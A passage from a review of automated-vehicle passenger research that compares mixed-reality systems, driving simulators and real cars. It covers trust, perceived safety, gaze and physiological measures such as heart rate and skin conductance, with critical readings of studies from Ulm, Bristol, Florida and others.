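According to *Validation of Hardware for looking around in a VR based Driving Simulation* (2024), a study of drivers, the choice of display might not change driving behaviour significantly in most scenarios, but it made a notable difference in some that tested drivers' perception and responses. If presence strongly controlled behaviour, a more immersive display should have changed it in more scenarios. A high presence score, whether from a questionnaire or bodily signals, shows that the virtual setting was convincing, but researchers still have to compare people's responses with those on the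 road.

### How mixed systems combine a real car with a virtual scene

A headset uses motion sensors to work out where the wearer is looking. In a car, the sensors detect a turn whether the passenger's head or the whole car turns, so the software has to track the two separately. The virtual car must turn with the real one, but the passenger's view of the cabin should change only when their head moves inside the car.

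Zou and colleagues tracked the car with a motion sensor and satellite positioning corrected to within 1 centimetre. Magnetic interference made the sensor's compass direction unreliable, so their software calculated the car's direction from its successive positions. This works only while the car is moving, and the researchers had to enter the starting direction manually.

Any display delay makes the picture lag behind the motion the passenger feels. Bu and colleagues measured a delay of about 35 milliseconds. In a car turning at 30 degrees per second, a virtual scene with that delay would be about 1 degree behind, which would put a pedestrian 15 metres away about 27 centimetres out of place. Passengers may not notice this on a straight road, but on a winding one these small errors recur.

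Systems that mix real and virtual elements differ mainly in which elements stay real. VR-OOM and the system that Zou and colleagues developed from it keep the car's real motion but replace everything the passenger sees. XR-OOM, a later system from some of the same researchers, shows the real cabin and street through cameras on the headset and adds virtual objects. Bu and colleagues built Portobello on XR-OOM to fix those objects to particular places on a route.

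MIRAGE, by Jansen and colleagues, goes further and alters the view of the real street. The software detects cars, people and traffic lights in a live camera image and can outline, recolour, blur or erase them. MRDRIVE, by Ebel and colleagues, combines a real cabin with a virtual street but does not move. In Islam, Shafin and Kabir's *Seeing What the Vehicle Sees* (2026), the headset wearer sits in a virtual car that copies the movements of a small robot vehicle driving itself around a closed course, without riding in the robot vehicle. A screen on the virtual dashboard shows the robot's camera image and decisions.

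| System | What stays real | Delay or mismatch | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VR-OOM | Motion | Bumps that passengers felt but did not see | Pilot with 6 people |
| Zou and colleagues' system | Motion and outside sound | Sounds with no match in the picture | 28 people in four settings |
| XR-OOM | Motion, cabin and street | Display delay of about 35 milliseconds | Drivers among virtual obstacles in a car park |
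| Portobello | Motion, cabin and street | The same delay, and position errors of up to 0.2 metres | 32 passengers, in a simulator and on a road |
| MIRAGE | Motion, cabin and an altered street | No more than 34 pictures a second | 9 experts on a 15-minute drive |
| MRDRIVE | Cabin | No motion; real and virtual parts must align to within 1 centimetre | Pilot with 2 people |
| Islam and colleagues' system | The vehicle's own decisions | About 30 milliseconds for movements; 10 camera pictures a second | None |

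Only Portobello and Zou and colleagues' system have been tested by having the same people take comparable rides in a simulator and a real car. To build Portobello's map, Bu and colleagues drove the route several times with a laser scanner on the roof and recorded more than a million points. The map let them place a virtual pedestrian at a particular crossing and stage the same event in the laboratory. The earlier XR-OOM system positioned objects relative to the car's starting point, which is adequate in a car park but not for a series of crossings on a public road.

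The virtual pedestrians still had obvious flaws. Portobello drew them only within 45 metres of the car, and one participant said they seemed to appear out of nowhere. If a bus had passed between the car and a virtual pedestrian, it would not have hidden the pedestrian. Bumps in the road also shook the virtual objects out of position, which made some participants feel sick. Even so, two participants said during the ride that they found it hard to tell virtual pedestrians from real ones.

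The headset was so uncomfortable that Bu and colleagues think the technology needs to improve before researchers use such systems in studies where the experience of the ride is critical. For now, Portobello is better suited to studying what passengers decide at a crossing than how comfortable they find the ride.

Researchers could use MIRAGE to repeat some simulator studies in real traffic. Jansen and colleagues cite laboratory findings that removing distracting objects from view might reduce stress in busy traffic. With MIRAGE, a passenger could ride down a real street while the software removed some pedestrians from the picture. At 34 pictures a second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 40 centimetres between pictures. The nine experts enjoyed the experience but pointed out technical limitations. The study did not test whether the effects calm ordinary passengers.

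MRDRIVE has a narrower use, which is to study how people use its touchscreen during an automated ride. Aligning the real and virtual parts still takes a lot of trial and error, and Ebel and colleagues leave further validation against real driving to future work. In *Be Yourself Driving*, Domingues et al. (2026) used a parked electric car in a similar way and compared a fully virtual view with a mixed one. Their 40 participants were driving, so the results would not apply directly to passengers.

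Islam and colleagues' system shows viewers real automated decisions, which a headset ride in a human-driven car cannot do, but it lacks the motion they would feel in the car. In 20 runs of about 70 seconds each, the virtual car's progress along the route differed from the robot's by an average of 2.28%, and the dashboard showed every decision correctly. These tests establish that the equipment works, but studies with people would have to show whether seeing the decisions helps passengers understand or trust the vehicle.

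### One question in a video, a simulator and a car

*Human&vehicle-in-the-loop test method in human factors research on automated vehicles* (Steimle, Stange and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on when real motion changes results. In this method, a person rides in a real test vehicle but encounters virtual road users. It extends vehicle-in-the-loop, an older method that engineers used to test driver-assistance systems. Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's Institute of Human Factors developed the original concept, according to the university's *Human-Machine Interaction* page.

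Steimle and colleagues examined how passengers experience an AV's encounters with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, in city traffic. They ran five studies: one with online videos, two in driving simulators and two in a test vehicle. In a scenario where the AV sped up or slowed down, the vehicle study showed the same pattern of results as the video and the simulator, but in one with sideways acceleration, the real vehicle's motion changed the pattern.

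This fits the Daimler experiment, in which greatly weakened braking barely changed the pattern of comfort ratings. Passengers may be able to judge braking by eye but need to feel a swerve to know whether they mind it. If so, researchers could use a video or a stationary headset to choose between two ways of slowing down for a pedestrian, but they should use a moving car to test ways of steering around a cyclist.

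Two scenarios are too few to establish that rule. They may have differed in more than the direction of the acceleration, and the comparison is between separate studies, so other differences between the studies could have contributed. The finding is still a serious problem for anyone who judges a method by how real it feels, because motion did not make the headset ride feel more real to Zou and colleagues' participants but did change what Steimle and colleagues would have concluded about the sideways manoeuvre.

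The test vehicle also leaves out part of what passengers would experience in traffic. Its motion is real, but passengers know that a virtual cyclist cannot be injured. The vehicle studies can therefore show how real motion affects passengers' judgements, but not how those judgements would change if the AV passed close to a real person.

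## Trust and perceived safety without real danger

The virtual traffic in these studies could not hurt anyone. This matters little when passengers judge how smoothly the vehicle brakes, but it matters more for trust, which researchers usually define partly by what a person stands to lose. If simulator passengers have nothing to lose, they may be rating something other than trust.

### Trust as an attitude

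The definition of trust most often used in AV research comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). It describes trust as the attitude that somebody or something acting for a person will help them reach a goal, although the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable if it goes wrong. An AV passenger's goal is usually to arrive unharmed. The passenger is uncertain because they don't know what the software will do next, and vulnerable because a mistake could injure them.

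Lee and See place this attitude in the middle of a chain from belief to behaviour. A passenger may believe that the car always brakes for cyclists, and this belief supports trust. Trust makes the passenger more inclined to take another ride, and that intention may lead to what Lee and See call reliance, such as booking the ride or reading a phone instead of watching the road. Reliance also depends on things like the fare and whether the last bus has gone, so a passenger may refuse a ride in an AV they trust or accept one in an AV they distrust.

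Other researchers define trust as an intention. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman call it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See describe this definition as the most widely accepted, and it suits passengers well because they control almost nothing. Both definitions treat vulnerability as essential to trust.

Perceived safety is different from trust in the software. A passenger may feel safe without trusting the software because an engineer is sitting behind the wheel, or may trust it but feel unsafe because of the lorry driver in the next lane.

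### Whether trust requires real danger

Lee and See write that trust is not a consideration when a person's goals do not depend on the other party. A simulator passenger probably wants to finish the session, get paid and avoid feeling sick, and the simulated car's driving affects only the last of these. Passengers asked how much they trust the vehicle may rate how competently it drives, predict how they would feel in a real one or repeat an opinion they already held.

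The wording of the trust question can make this worse. In *Trust in an Autonomously driven Simulator and Vehicle Performing Maneuvers*, Morgan, Williams and colleagues (2018) asked simulator participants how much they had trusted "the automated vehicle simulator" during the last manoeuvre. A participant could reasonably give the highest rating because a simulator can't cause a real collision.

The best reply to the objection that simulators involve no real danger is that people bring their attitudes into the laboratory. A person does not have to be in danger to believe that AVs overlook cyclists, or to change their mind after watching the software handle several cyclists well. On this view, a simulator only has to show how the car drives and help people imagine the consequences of a mistake.

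In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found that simulated risk can greatly change trust ratings. Forty people took drives of about 15 minutes in a simulated automated car. They could watch videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety, so they were drivers rather than passengers. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times per drive.

The first drive was sunny and the automation worked well. The second drive had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half their payment depended on how the drive went, though everyone received the full amount. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77. Participants took over control more often (3.3 times per drive instead of 1.3) and looked at the video less (27% of the time instead of 42%).

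People clearly responded to the second drive, but not necessarily to danger. The swerves were evidence that the automation was driving worse, which is enough reason for a sensible person to trust it less. To isolate the effect of danger, researchers would have to keep the driving identical and change only the consequences of a mistake. The low-risk drive also always came first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order should have worked against their result because trust usually grows with use, and their argument seems fair.

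Ebinger and colleagues offered participants money, part of which they could lose, to make up for their lack of vulnerability. Losing part of a payment is a small loss compared with an injury. Participants could also take over when they became worried, which a passenger cannot do. Earlier results that they cite on risk and reliance were mixed. In a desk-based driving game, more extreme events, such as burning cars, made players take over more often, but in another study people relied on navigation advice just as much when the situation was riskier.

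Imagined risk can therefore lower trust ratings, at least when the car also drives worse. Studies need to include a real vehicle to test whether it lowers them as much as real danger would.

### The Ulm project

Researchers at Ulm University in Germany compared human and automated driving from the passenger's point of view, first on public roads and then in a simulator. On the road, 11 students rode in the middle of the back seat of an automated research car, with two engineers in front, as the law required. Each student rode the same route twice, once with one engineer steering and once with the software driving and that engineer's hands off the wheel. The route went through a village and a roundabout, then onto a fast road.

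The students answered an 11-item trust questionnaire before and after each ride. Averaged across both times, they trusted the human driver more than the automation (4.61 versus 4.30, p = 0.03). The human scored 4.38 and the automation 4.14 before the ride, compared with 4.86 and 4.49 after it. About two-thirds of the final gap therefore existed before the car moved, and the change during the ride did not differ significantly between the human and the automation. The road result seems to reflect the students' expectations at least as much as their experience.

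Skin conductance, recorded by sensors on two fingers, did not differ significantly at the beginning of the drive, but it was higher under automation while the car joined the fast road (p = 0.02). The merge period ran from a road sign at the start of the ramp until the car had merged. No other car was ever ahead on the ramp, so the merges were fairly comparable. The researchers suggest that merging felt more critical to safety than the rest of the route, and therefore more stressful with software in control.

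This is one of the few measurements of a real automated merge from the passenger's seat, but it is weak evidence. The researchers singled out the merge after inspecting the recordings, and any of several events on a route might show a difference by chance. The students were dressed for a cold day while the car's computers heated the cabin. They also had to brace themselves on the middle seat, and movement can affect the readings. Students who trusted the driver more tended to have lower skin conductance (correlations of −0.59 for the human and −0.44 for the automation), but neither correlation was significant with so few people.

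The two rides differed in more than who was driving. The automated ride took 4 minutes 16 seconds on average, 36 seconds longer than the human-driven one, because the software slowed down more before bends and stop lines. Passengers may have trusted it less because it seemed hesitant. Two engineers were also ready to take over, so the rating for the automation may include some trust in the engineers.

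#### The same software with a pretend driver

The researchers designed the simulator experiment to separate the effect of who appeared to be driving from the effect of driving style. Twenty-four students sat in the passenger seat of a fixed-base simulator for four motorway rides of just over four minutes each. Software drove on every ride, while an experimenter in the driver's seat either pretended to steer or sat with hands off the wheel.

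On the two defensive rides, the car began to overtake when it was 150 metres behind the vehicle in front, and on the two sporty rides it waited until the gap was 80 metres. At 130 kilometres per hour, a stationary obstacle 80 metres ahead would have required full braking. The students rated their trust and described each ride in five words or phrases.

| Ride | Average trust | Positive descriptions | Negative descriptions |
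|---|---|---|---|
| "Human", defensive | 5.69 | 90 | 19 |
| Automation, defensive | 4.75 | 73 | 41 |
| "Human", sporty | 4.18 | 55 | 59 |
| Automation, sporty | 4.05 | 63 | 52 |

When the car drove defensively, the students trusted it almost one point more if they thought a person was driving. When it drove in the sporty style, the gap shrank to 0.13, and the students used more negative descriptions for the supposed human than for the automation. The extra trust in a human apparently depended on the human driving carefully. For future rides, 15 students preferred a human driver, nine had no preference and none chose the automation.

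The students may have rated the human rides higher out of politeness, since the supposed driver sat next to them, but this effect can't have been very strong, given how they rated the sporty rides. Six students noticed similarities between the human and automated rides, though none before the third ride, and their ratings followed the same pattern as everyone else's.

Skin conductance did not closely follow the trust ratings. It was higher on average during the sporty rides than the defensive ones, but who appeared to be driving made no significant difference. The fixed-base simulator therefore did not reproduce the main physiological result from the road, where arousal during the merge depended on who was driving. But the simulator rides had no such merge, and in the real car, the driving style changed along with the driver.

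The simulator experiment isolated what people believe about human and automated drivers. The road experiment tested those beliefs together with the software's actual driving and the reassurance of having engineers on board. Participants in both experiments preferred the human driver, so the preference does not seem to depend on real danger. This doesn't show that the simulator would have predicted how passengers reacted to that particular car.

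Not every study finds a preference for human drivers. The Ulm researchers cite an online study by Kohn and colleagues in which people watched videos of driving errors and judged human and automated drivers equally trustworthy. In a simulator study by Wintersberger and colleagues, passengers' stress and emotions were the same whether a woman, a man or an automated system appeared to drive, but the study did not measure trust. For *In the passenger seat*, researchers gave 50 simulator passengers identical human and automated drives and grouped the passengers by how much they had trusted automation beforehand. Grouping passengers the same way in road studies would help separate their prior opinions from their response to the ride.

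### What the Ulm passengers looked at

Strauch, Mühl and colleagues (2019), in *Real autonomous driving from a passenger's perspective*, analysed eye movements from the same project. They counted how often passengers looked at places relevant to safety, such as the road and the steering wheel. Passengers looked at these places more often under automation than with a human driver, but mainly in the real car. The difference in trust appeared mainly in the simulator.

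This need not contradict the significant trust difference among the 11 students on the road. The two papers share the simulator experiment, and probably most of the road data as well, so their results are not independent. The true gap could also easily be the same in both settings. On the road, the human scored about 0.31 points higher than the automation. In the simulator, the gap was about 0.54, averaged across the defensive and sporty rides. The reported test results imply standard errors of roughly 0.14 and 0.21 for these gaps, so the difference between them, 0.23, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.25.

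The trust gap on the road may or may not be significant depending on which ratings the researchers use. Combining the ratings from before and after each ride gives a steadier score than the later ratings alone, and with 11 people that could change the result. Strauch and colleagues describe a small trust gap as a consistent finding, so "mainly in the simulator" probably means that the evidence was clearer there, not that people on the road trusted both drivers equally.

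The gaze result is harder to explain away, and it supports the objection that simulators lack real danger. Simulator passengers said they trusted the automation less but did not watch it noticeably more closely, whereas people in the real car did. In Lee and See's terms, the attitude of distrust appeared in both settings, but the closer monitoring that should follow from it appeared mainly where a mistake could have hurt someone.

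Other explanations are possible. The real automation drove more slowly than the engineer, which may have drawn attention to the road. A steering wheel turning by itself in a real car is also a novelty, and looking at it counted as relevant to safety. The passengers sat in the middle of the back seat on the road and in the front passenger seat in the simulator, so their views differed.

Gaze can't simply replace trust ratings. Strauch and colleagues found that the two were less closely related in passengers than in recent studies of drivers. A distrustful driver watches the road so they can brake in time, but a distrustful passenger may watch anxiously or look away, because watching won't help them stop the car.

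### The same junctions in a simulator and a real AV

Morgan and colleagues avoided the problem of different driving styles by using the same decision-making software in a fixed-base simulator and a real AV. Forty-six people aged 22 to 78 took part in Bristol, England. The AV, a converted off-road car called the Wildcat, drove around a university car park and its approach roads at up to 20 miles per hour, with a safety driver on board and marshals along the route. The simulator reproduced this route.

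Each ten-minute circuit included seven turns at T-junctions, some with other vehicles approaching. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 immediately after each turn. Trust averaged 7.86 in the simulator and 7.76 in the Wildcat. The researchers had expected it to be higher in the simulator throughout, but of their three comparisons, each covering a pair of similar turns, only the one for left turns out of a side road showed this.

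There is fairly good evidence that trust was similar in the two settings for right turns into a side road. The reported statistics imply that average trust differed by less than 0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval that excludes differences larger than about a third of a point. But for left turns out of the side road, they imply that trust was nearly 0.8 points higher in the simulator. This is a sizeable difference, even though the overall averages were almost equal.

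People trusted the AV more after right turns where it had to wait for another vehicle than after right turns on an empty road, although the researchers had expected an approaching vehicle to lower trust. This happened in both settings, with no significant interaction. The AV always gave way, and the researchers suggest the wait made the turn feel more controlled. Passengers probably saw the wait as evidence that the car had noticed the other vehicle.

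That effect had the same direction in both settings, but its size is uncertain. For right turns into the side road, waiting raised trust by an average of about 0.34 points, but the effect in the simulator could differ from the effect in the Wildcat by about 0.3 points. A developer could conclude that visibly giving way raises trust in both settings, but not that it raises trust by the same amount.

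Several features of the experiment made the simulator and Wildcat ratings more likely to agree. The same people rated both vehicles and may have tried to be consistent. Their general trust in technology correlated with most of their ratings in the simulator (0.28 to 0.54) and all of them in the Wildcat (0.35 to 0.50), so the ratings partly reflected opinions they already held. They had also volunteered for a study about AVs, and many may have liked new technology.

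The comparison left out people who did not complete two circuits in the simulator. By the third circuit, 24% had dropped out, as nausea was common. Nobody became very ill in the Wildcat, but one person stopped because they felt uncomfortable. If illness or unease lowers trust, the results from the remaining 37 people overstate trust in both vehicles. Even in the real vehicle, the danger was slight because of the low speed, the marshals and an emergency stop that participants could activate themselves.

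Tomasevic and colleagues reported similar agreement at Monash University. Ratings of safety and of willingness to resume control were similar enough on the road and in the simulator that the researchers considered the simulator valid. With only 20 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference. Willingness to resume control is an intention, which is closer to behaviour than trust is, but participants could state it without having to act on it in either setting. The Ulm gaze data are a reason to measure what people do as well.

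### Older drivers in a simulator and a shuttle

After their experts compared a simulated shuttle route with a real one, the Florida researchers tested both vehicles with passengers. In *UF & UAB's Phase I Demonstration Study*, Classen, Sisiopiku and colleagues (2021) recruited 104 drivers aged 65 or over. Each person tried both the simulator and the automated shuttle, in random order. They answered a questionnaire at the start and after each ride, and the researchers converted their answers to scores from 0 to 100.

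| Score | Order | Start | After first ride | After second ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Simulator, then shuttle | 67 | 75 | 70 |
| Trust | Shuttle, then simulator | 62 | 73 | 74 |
| Perceived safety | Simulator, then shuttle | 73 | 81 | 79 |
| Perceived safety | Shuttle, then simulator | 70 | 78 | 78 |
| Intention to use | Simulator, then shuttle | 77 | 78 | 82 |
| Intention to use | Shuttle, then simulator | 76 | 82 | 78 |

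Another table in the study swaps the two groups' starting scores, but the researchers' follow-up tests fit the values above. The groups did not differ significantly at the start.

The first ride raised trust and perceived safety, whether it was in the simulator or the shuttle. People who started in the simulator lost most of their extra trust after riding in the shuttle, while those who started in the shuttle kept theirs. The simulator probably did not give the first group false confidence, because trust after the shuttle was similar in both groups (70 and 73) and was only a little higher after the simulator.

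Intention to use showed the opposite pattern. It was 78 after the simulator and 82 after the shuttle, whichever came first. The differences are small, and the only statistically significant change from the start was the rise after the shuttle in the shuttle-first group. Still, a simulator that slightly overestimates trust might also underestimate how willing people are to use the vehicle.

The study provides little evidence about danger, however. The researchers had planned to run the shuttle along the route in central Gainesville that the simulator imitated, but because of federal restrictions it drove around a deserted bus depot at about 10 miles per hour, with no other traffic. The simulated ride included pedestrians, parked cars and other vehicles and reached 35 miles per hour. In these respects the simulated ride was more like an ordinary trip than the real one was, and the dull depot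 may explain why trust fell after the shuttle ride.

The study also had no comparison group that answered the questionnaire repeatedly without taking any rides. Part of the increase in trust may come from spending a pleasant morning with researchers who believed in the technology. The safety operator explained the vehicle's features during the shuttle ride. Participants were also highly educated, with just over half holding a master's degree or doctorate.

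### Which effects keep their direction

At Ulm, passengers favoured a human driver over automation both on the road and in the simulator. In Bristol, passengers trusted the car more after it had given way before turning right, and in Florida trust rose after a first ride in either vehicle. People can base these judgements on their expectations or on the car's decisions, and a simulator can supply both. None of the studies shows that the effects are the same size in a simulator as on the road.

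The largest effect in the Ulm simulator was that defensive driving scored about 1.1 points higher for trust than sporty driving, averaged over the apparent drivers. The researchers did not compare driving styles on the road, where real danger could matter more than it does in a comparison between two careful drivers. Starting to overtake 80 metres behind another vehicle may look only impatient on a screen but feel reckless in a real car at 130 kilometres per hour.

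Perceived safety may also be more sensitive to the setting than trust. Ratings on the road and in the simulator were similar in the studies by Classen and colleagues and by Tomasevic and colleagues. But in the study by Bu and colleagues, passengers felt less safe on a public street than in the simulator, although their trust was about the same. One possible explanation is that they thought equally well of the driver in both places but were aware that only the street had real traffic. The headset and the researcher at the wheel complicate this comparison, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in an ordinary AV.

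A better test would keep the car and its software the same and change only the danger. Passengers could experience the same manoeuvres on a closed road and then on an open one, while researchers recorded ratings, gaze and willingness to look away from the road. But a safety operator would probably be on board, as in the real AVs at Ulm, Bristol and Gainesville, so the results might not apply to a first ride in a driverless taxi.

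## Physiological responses: what heart rate, sweating and breathing can show

Passengers' ratings of trust and safety depend on how they understand the question, what they remember of the ride and what they are willing to admit. Sensors avoid these problems, and researchers can use the same sensor in a simulator and in a car. *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress* (Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro, 2021) describes bodily measures of stress as objective and continuous. *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios on the induction intensity*, a study of carsickness in electric cars, adds that passengers' awareness is less likely to influence them. On this view, if a passenger's heart speeds up as much when a simulated lorry cuts in as when a real one does, the simulator has reproduced the experience, regardless of what the passenger says about it.

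The argument assumes that the signal has the same cause in both settings, but a stuffy laboratory could produce the same skin conductance as a frightening road, and sunshine through a windscreen could make the readings from two equally calm rides differ. It also assumes that researchers can compare the size of readings from separate sessions, but the usual ways of processing the data often prevent this.

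### How a moving car disturbs the signals

Skin conductance has a slow and a fast component. As Scharringa (2025) explains in *Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals*, the slow (tonic) component is a baseline that changes gradually and differs widely between people. The fast (phasic) component consists of small waves on top of that baseline. People at rest produce about three of these waves a minute without any obvious cause, and highly aroused people produce about 20. At that higher rate, a new wave starts about every three seconds, so a wave that appears after a lorry cuts in may not be a response to it.

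Heat mainly affects the slow component of skin conductance. In recordings Scharringa analysed from a Wizard-of-Oz ride around a closed German test track, passengers' skin conductance rose steadily from lap to lap. Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018), in *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, found a similar rise in a simulator and thought people had probably just become warm. In both studies, the researchers subtracted a fitted straight line from the recordings to correct for the rise. This removes the effect of a warming cabin, but it would also remove the effect of any worry that grew steadily during the ride.

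Movement can cause sudden jumps in skin conductance readings. Beggiato and colleagues measured skin conductance with a wristband and found that the readings shifted when participants moved a hand, for example to rest it on a knee, and also depended on how tightly the band was fastened. People can sit still in a fixed-base simulator, but in a car they steady themselves in bends and under braking, often the moments that interest researchers most.

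Heart-rate variability tends to fall under stress. To calculate it, researchers often time the intervals between heartbeats and take the difference between each interval and the next. They then square these differences, average them and take the square root. For intervals of 800, 840 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 40 and −30, and the result is about 35 milliseconds.

Another measure, the LF/HF ratio, divides slow fluctuations in heart rate by fast ones, and researchers often treat a high ratio as a sign of stress. The fast fluctuations largely follow breathing, at rates of about 9 to 24 breaths a minute. If a relaxed passenger breathes more slowly than that, these fluctuations are counted as slow, which raises the ratio and makes the passenger look stressed. The slowest fluctuations in the ratio take 25 seconds each, so a short event on the road provides very little data.

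Talking changes breathing patterns, and so can the company of another person. In *Carrying a passenger and relaxation before driving*, a simulator study of young drivers, breathing sped up in those who drove alone but not in those with a passenger, perhaps because drivers with a passenger were talking. Having a passenger also raised the slow component of skin conductance, but not heart rate. In road studies, a safety operator and often a researcher sit in the car. If simulator participants ride alone, the lack of company could itself make their responses differ from those on the road.

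Carsickness is another possible cause of higher readings. *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios* uses skin conductance, breathing rate and heart rate as signs of carsickness, while other researchers use the same measures as signs of fear or distrust. Passengers get more ill in cars than in simulators, so higher readings late in a long road ride may reflect nausea.

### How standardising hides differences between settings

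Heart rate and sweating differ so much between people that researchers usually express each person's readings relative to that person's own rest period or average. Beggiato and colleagues used z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a reading is above or below the person's own average. Using relative readings makes sense for comparing events within one setting, but it can hide a difference between settings.

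Suppose the same passenger takes one ride in a simulator and another on a real road, and each ride includes an empty stretch, a cyclist and a lorry that cuts in. Just before each ride, the passenger's resting heart rate is 66 beats per minute in the simulator and 78 in the parked car.

| Heart rate (invented) | Setting | Empty stretch | Cyclist | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Simulator | 68 | 70 | 72 |
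| Raw | Road | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| Minus rest | Simulator | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Minus rest | Road | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Minus session average | Simulator | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Minus session average | Road | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Z-score | Simulator | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Z-score | Road | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The passenger's heart rate is 12 beats a minute higher on the empty real road than on the empty simulated one, and it changes twice as much between the empty stretch and the lorry on the real road. Subtracting the resting rate makes the two empty stretches look identical, because the passenger was already nervous when that rate was measured in the parked car. Subtracting the session average hides the difference in overall heart rate but preserves the difference in the reaction to the lorry. Converting to z-scores removes both differences, so the simulator seems to match the road perfectly.

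If researchers subtract each session's own average, they can't test absolute validity, because every session then averages zero. With z-scores, they also can't test the strict form of relative validity, which requires the reactions to be the same size, and can only check whether the pattern is similar.

One solution is to standardize both of a person's sessions using a single average and standard deviation. Another is to measure resting heart rate in a neutral room on a different day. These methods work less well for skin conductance, because its raw values can differ between sessions due to room temperature and sensor fit rather than the ride.

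### How drivers react to a sudden hazard

Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021), in *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, tested whether a moving-base simulator produces the same bodily reactions as a real car. Forty-one people drove laps of a private 1.5-kilometre circuit, or a virtual copy of it, for about 20 minutes. Twice, a gym ball one metre across suddenly crossed the road in front of them as they drove at 60 kilometres per hour. Twenty-eight drove the real car first and the simulator a few weeks later, and the other 13 drove only the simulator.

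In the real car, average heart rate was about 5 beats per minute higher when the ball appeared than on a lap without it, and the fast component of skin conductance roughly doubled. In the simulator, neither signal rose significantly. With the ball present, people took about two more breaths a minute in the car than in the simulator. They braked about equally hard in both, so braking effort probably doesn't explain the difference, although the ball made people steer more in the real car. Gemonet and colleagues suggest that drivers did not see the virtual ball as a threat because they knew it could not hurt them.

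The heart-rate result is the most convincing because it held when the researchers compared responses in the real car with those of the 13 people who had never driven it. The skin-conductance result did not hold. Breathing was faster in the car than in this group with or without the ball, so the ball may not have been the cause.

The first ball may also have startled people a little in the simulator. When Gemonet and colleagues compared their two simulator groups, heart rate was about 4 beats per minute higher at the first ball than at the second. The LF/HF ratio rose at the first ball in both settings and stayed high, but each measurement lasted only 30 seconds, barely longer than one of the slowest heart-rate fluctuations used to calculate the ratio.

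During ordinary driving without the ball, the researchers found no significant differences in heart rate, breathing or skin conductance between the car and the simulator, and concluded that the simulator had absolute validity for these measures. That conclusion is too strong, because they did not run an equivalence test and they adjusted each person's signals using a five-minute rest in the car or simulator just before the drive. As in the invented example, anyone who was already tense in the parked car would have had a higher baseline, which could have hidden a difference in level.

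Kerautret and colleagues cite a study by Johnson and colleagues (2011) that found higher heart rates in real vehicles. Johnson and colleagues first measured responses to three surprises in a fixed-base simulator: a car pulling out from the roadside and two traffic lights turning amber. Heart rate rose by about 4 beats per minute in the 15 seconds after these events. They then compared similar drives in a simulator and on the road. Heart rate changed by a similar amount from rest to driving in both, but average and maximum heart rates were higher on the road.

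The two studies seem to conflict on whether a virtual surprise can raise heart rate. Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. Gemonet and colleagues averaged heart rate over 30 seconds, starting ten seconds before the ball. A rise of 4 beats per minute lasting 15 seconds would have raised that average by only 2, which is harder to detect. The virtual car pulling out may also have been more alarming than the virtual ball.

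Kerautret and colleagues combined a larger set of evidence, 25 comparisons of heart rate in more and less stressful driving. Stress raised heart rate by 0.37 standard deviations in real vehicles and 0.41 in simulators. This similarity appears to support the use of simulators, but the two figures come from different experiments. A simulated emergency may have been much more extreme than the heavy traffic in a road study, so different causes could have produced similar effects. Kerautret and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend testing the same people with the same stressful events in both settings.

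Stress had no significant overall effect on skin conductance, breathing rate or the LF/HF ratio. For skin conductance, the estimated effect was large (0.96) but very uncertain, because results varied widely across the seven studies. Skin conductance may be a sensitive measure in some experiments and nearly useless in others.

### What changes for a passenger

Gemonet et al. and Johnson et al. both studied drivers. A driver who sees a ball has to brake or steer, and preparing to act can change heart rate independently of fear. Passengers have nothing to do, so their heart rates may respond differently. They may also be more frightened because they can't influence what happens, which could make the gap between simulator and road larger for them than for drivers.

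In the simulator study by Beggiato and colleagues, 40 people sat in the driver's seat of an automated car whose pedals and steering wheel did not work. The car, travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, approached a lorry doing 80 and began braking only 9 metres behind it. Each person experienced this six times, and participants pressed a lever to report discomfort in 208 of the 240 approaches. Heart rate fell during discomfort, although the researchers had expected it to rise. Heart-rate variability also fell, as expected, and skin conductance hardly changed.

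Beggiato and colleagues suggest that the heart slowed because people were preparing to act, as it does in golfers before a putt. If so, fear could raise a passenger's heart rate while readiness to act lowers it, and the two effects might cancel out. The same heart rate in the simulator and on the road would then be poor evidence that the passenger felt the same in both. Participants blinked less and leaned back while the car closed in on the lorry, so posture and eye movements may be more informative than heart rate here. In a real car, though, leaning back is easy to confuse with the effects of braking.

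Kerautret and colleagues found only three suitable heart-rate studies of fully automated driving, with 44 participants in total. They estimated that stress raised heart rate by 0.09 standard deviations in automated driving, compared with 0.47 in manual driving. The 95% confidence interval for automated driving ran from −0.33 to 0.51, so stress could lower heart rate modestly or raise it as much as in manual driving.

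#### Older women in a supposedly automated car

*Examining stress among older women during travel in autonomous vehicles* (*Applied Ergonomics*, January 2027) reports an experiment with real motion. Eighteen women aged 60 or over took two six-minute trips on a closed course, one with an ordinary driver and one in a car they believed was automated. Heart rate and heart-rate variability indicated that stress grew during the supposedly automated ride and fell during the ordinary one. Skin-conductance responses were longer and stronger in the supposedly automated car.

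The results show that passengers' bodies can respond differently to a car they believe is automated, even without public traffic, but not that belief alone caused the difference. *Driverless Cars Are Here*, Coburn's magazine article on the experiment, reports that a hidden person drove the car remotely with a delay of about 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 kilometres per hour travels 1.7 metres. The women may have been reacting to slightly late steering and braking, which real automation need not have.

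In the supposedly automated car, a safety driver sat beside the passenger with hands just below the wheel, ready to grab it. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies new technology and whom Coburn also quotes, thinks this was awkward enough to cause stress by itself. Many studies of real AVs also use a safety driver, so the same stress could affect their physiological results.

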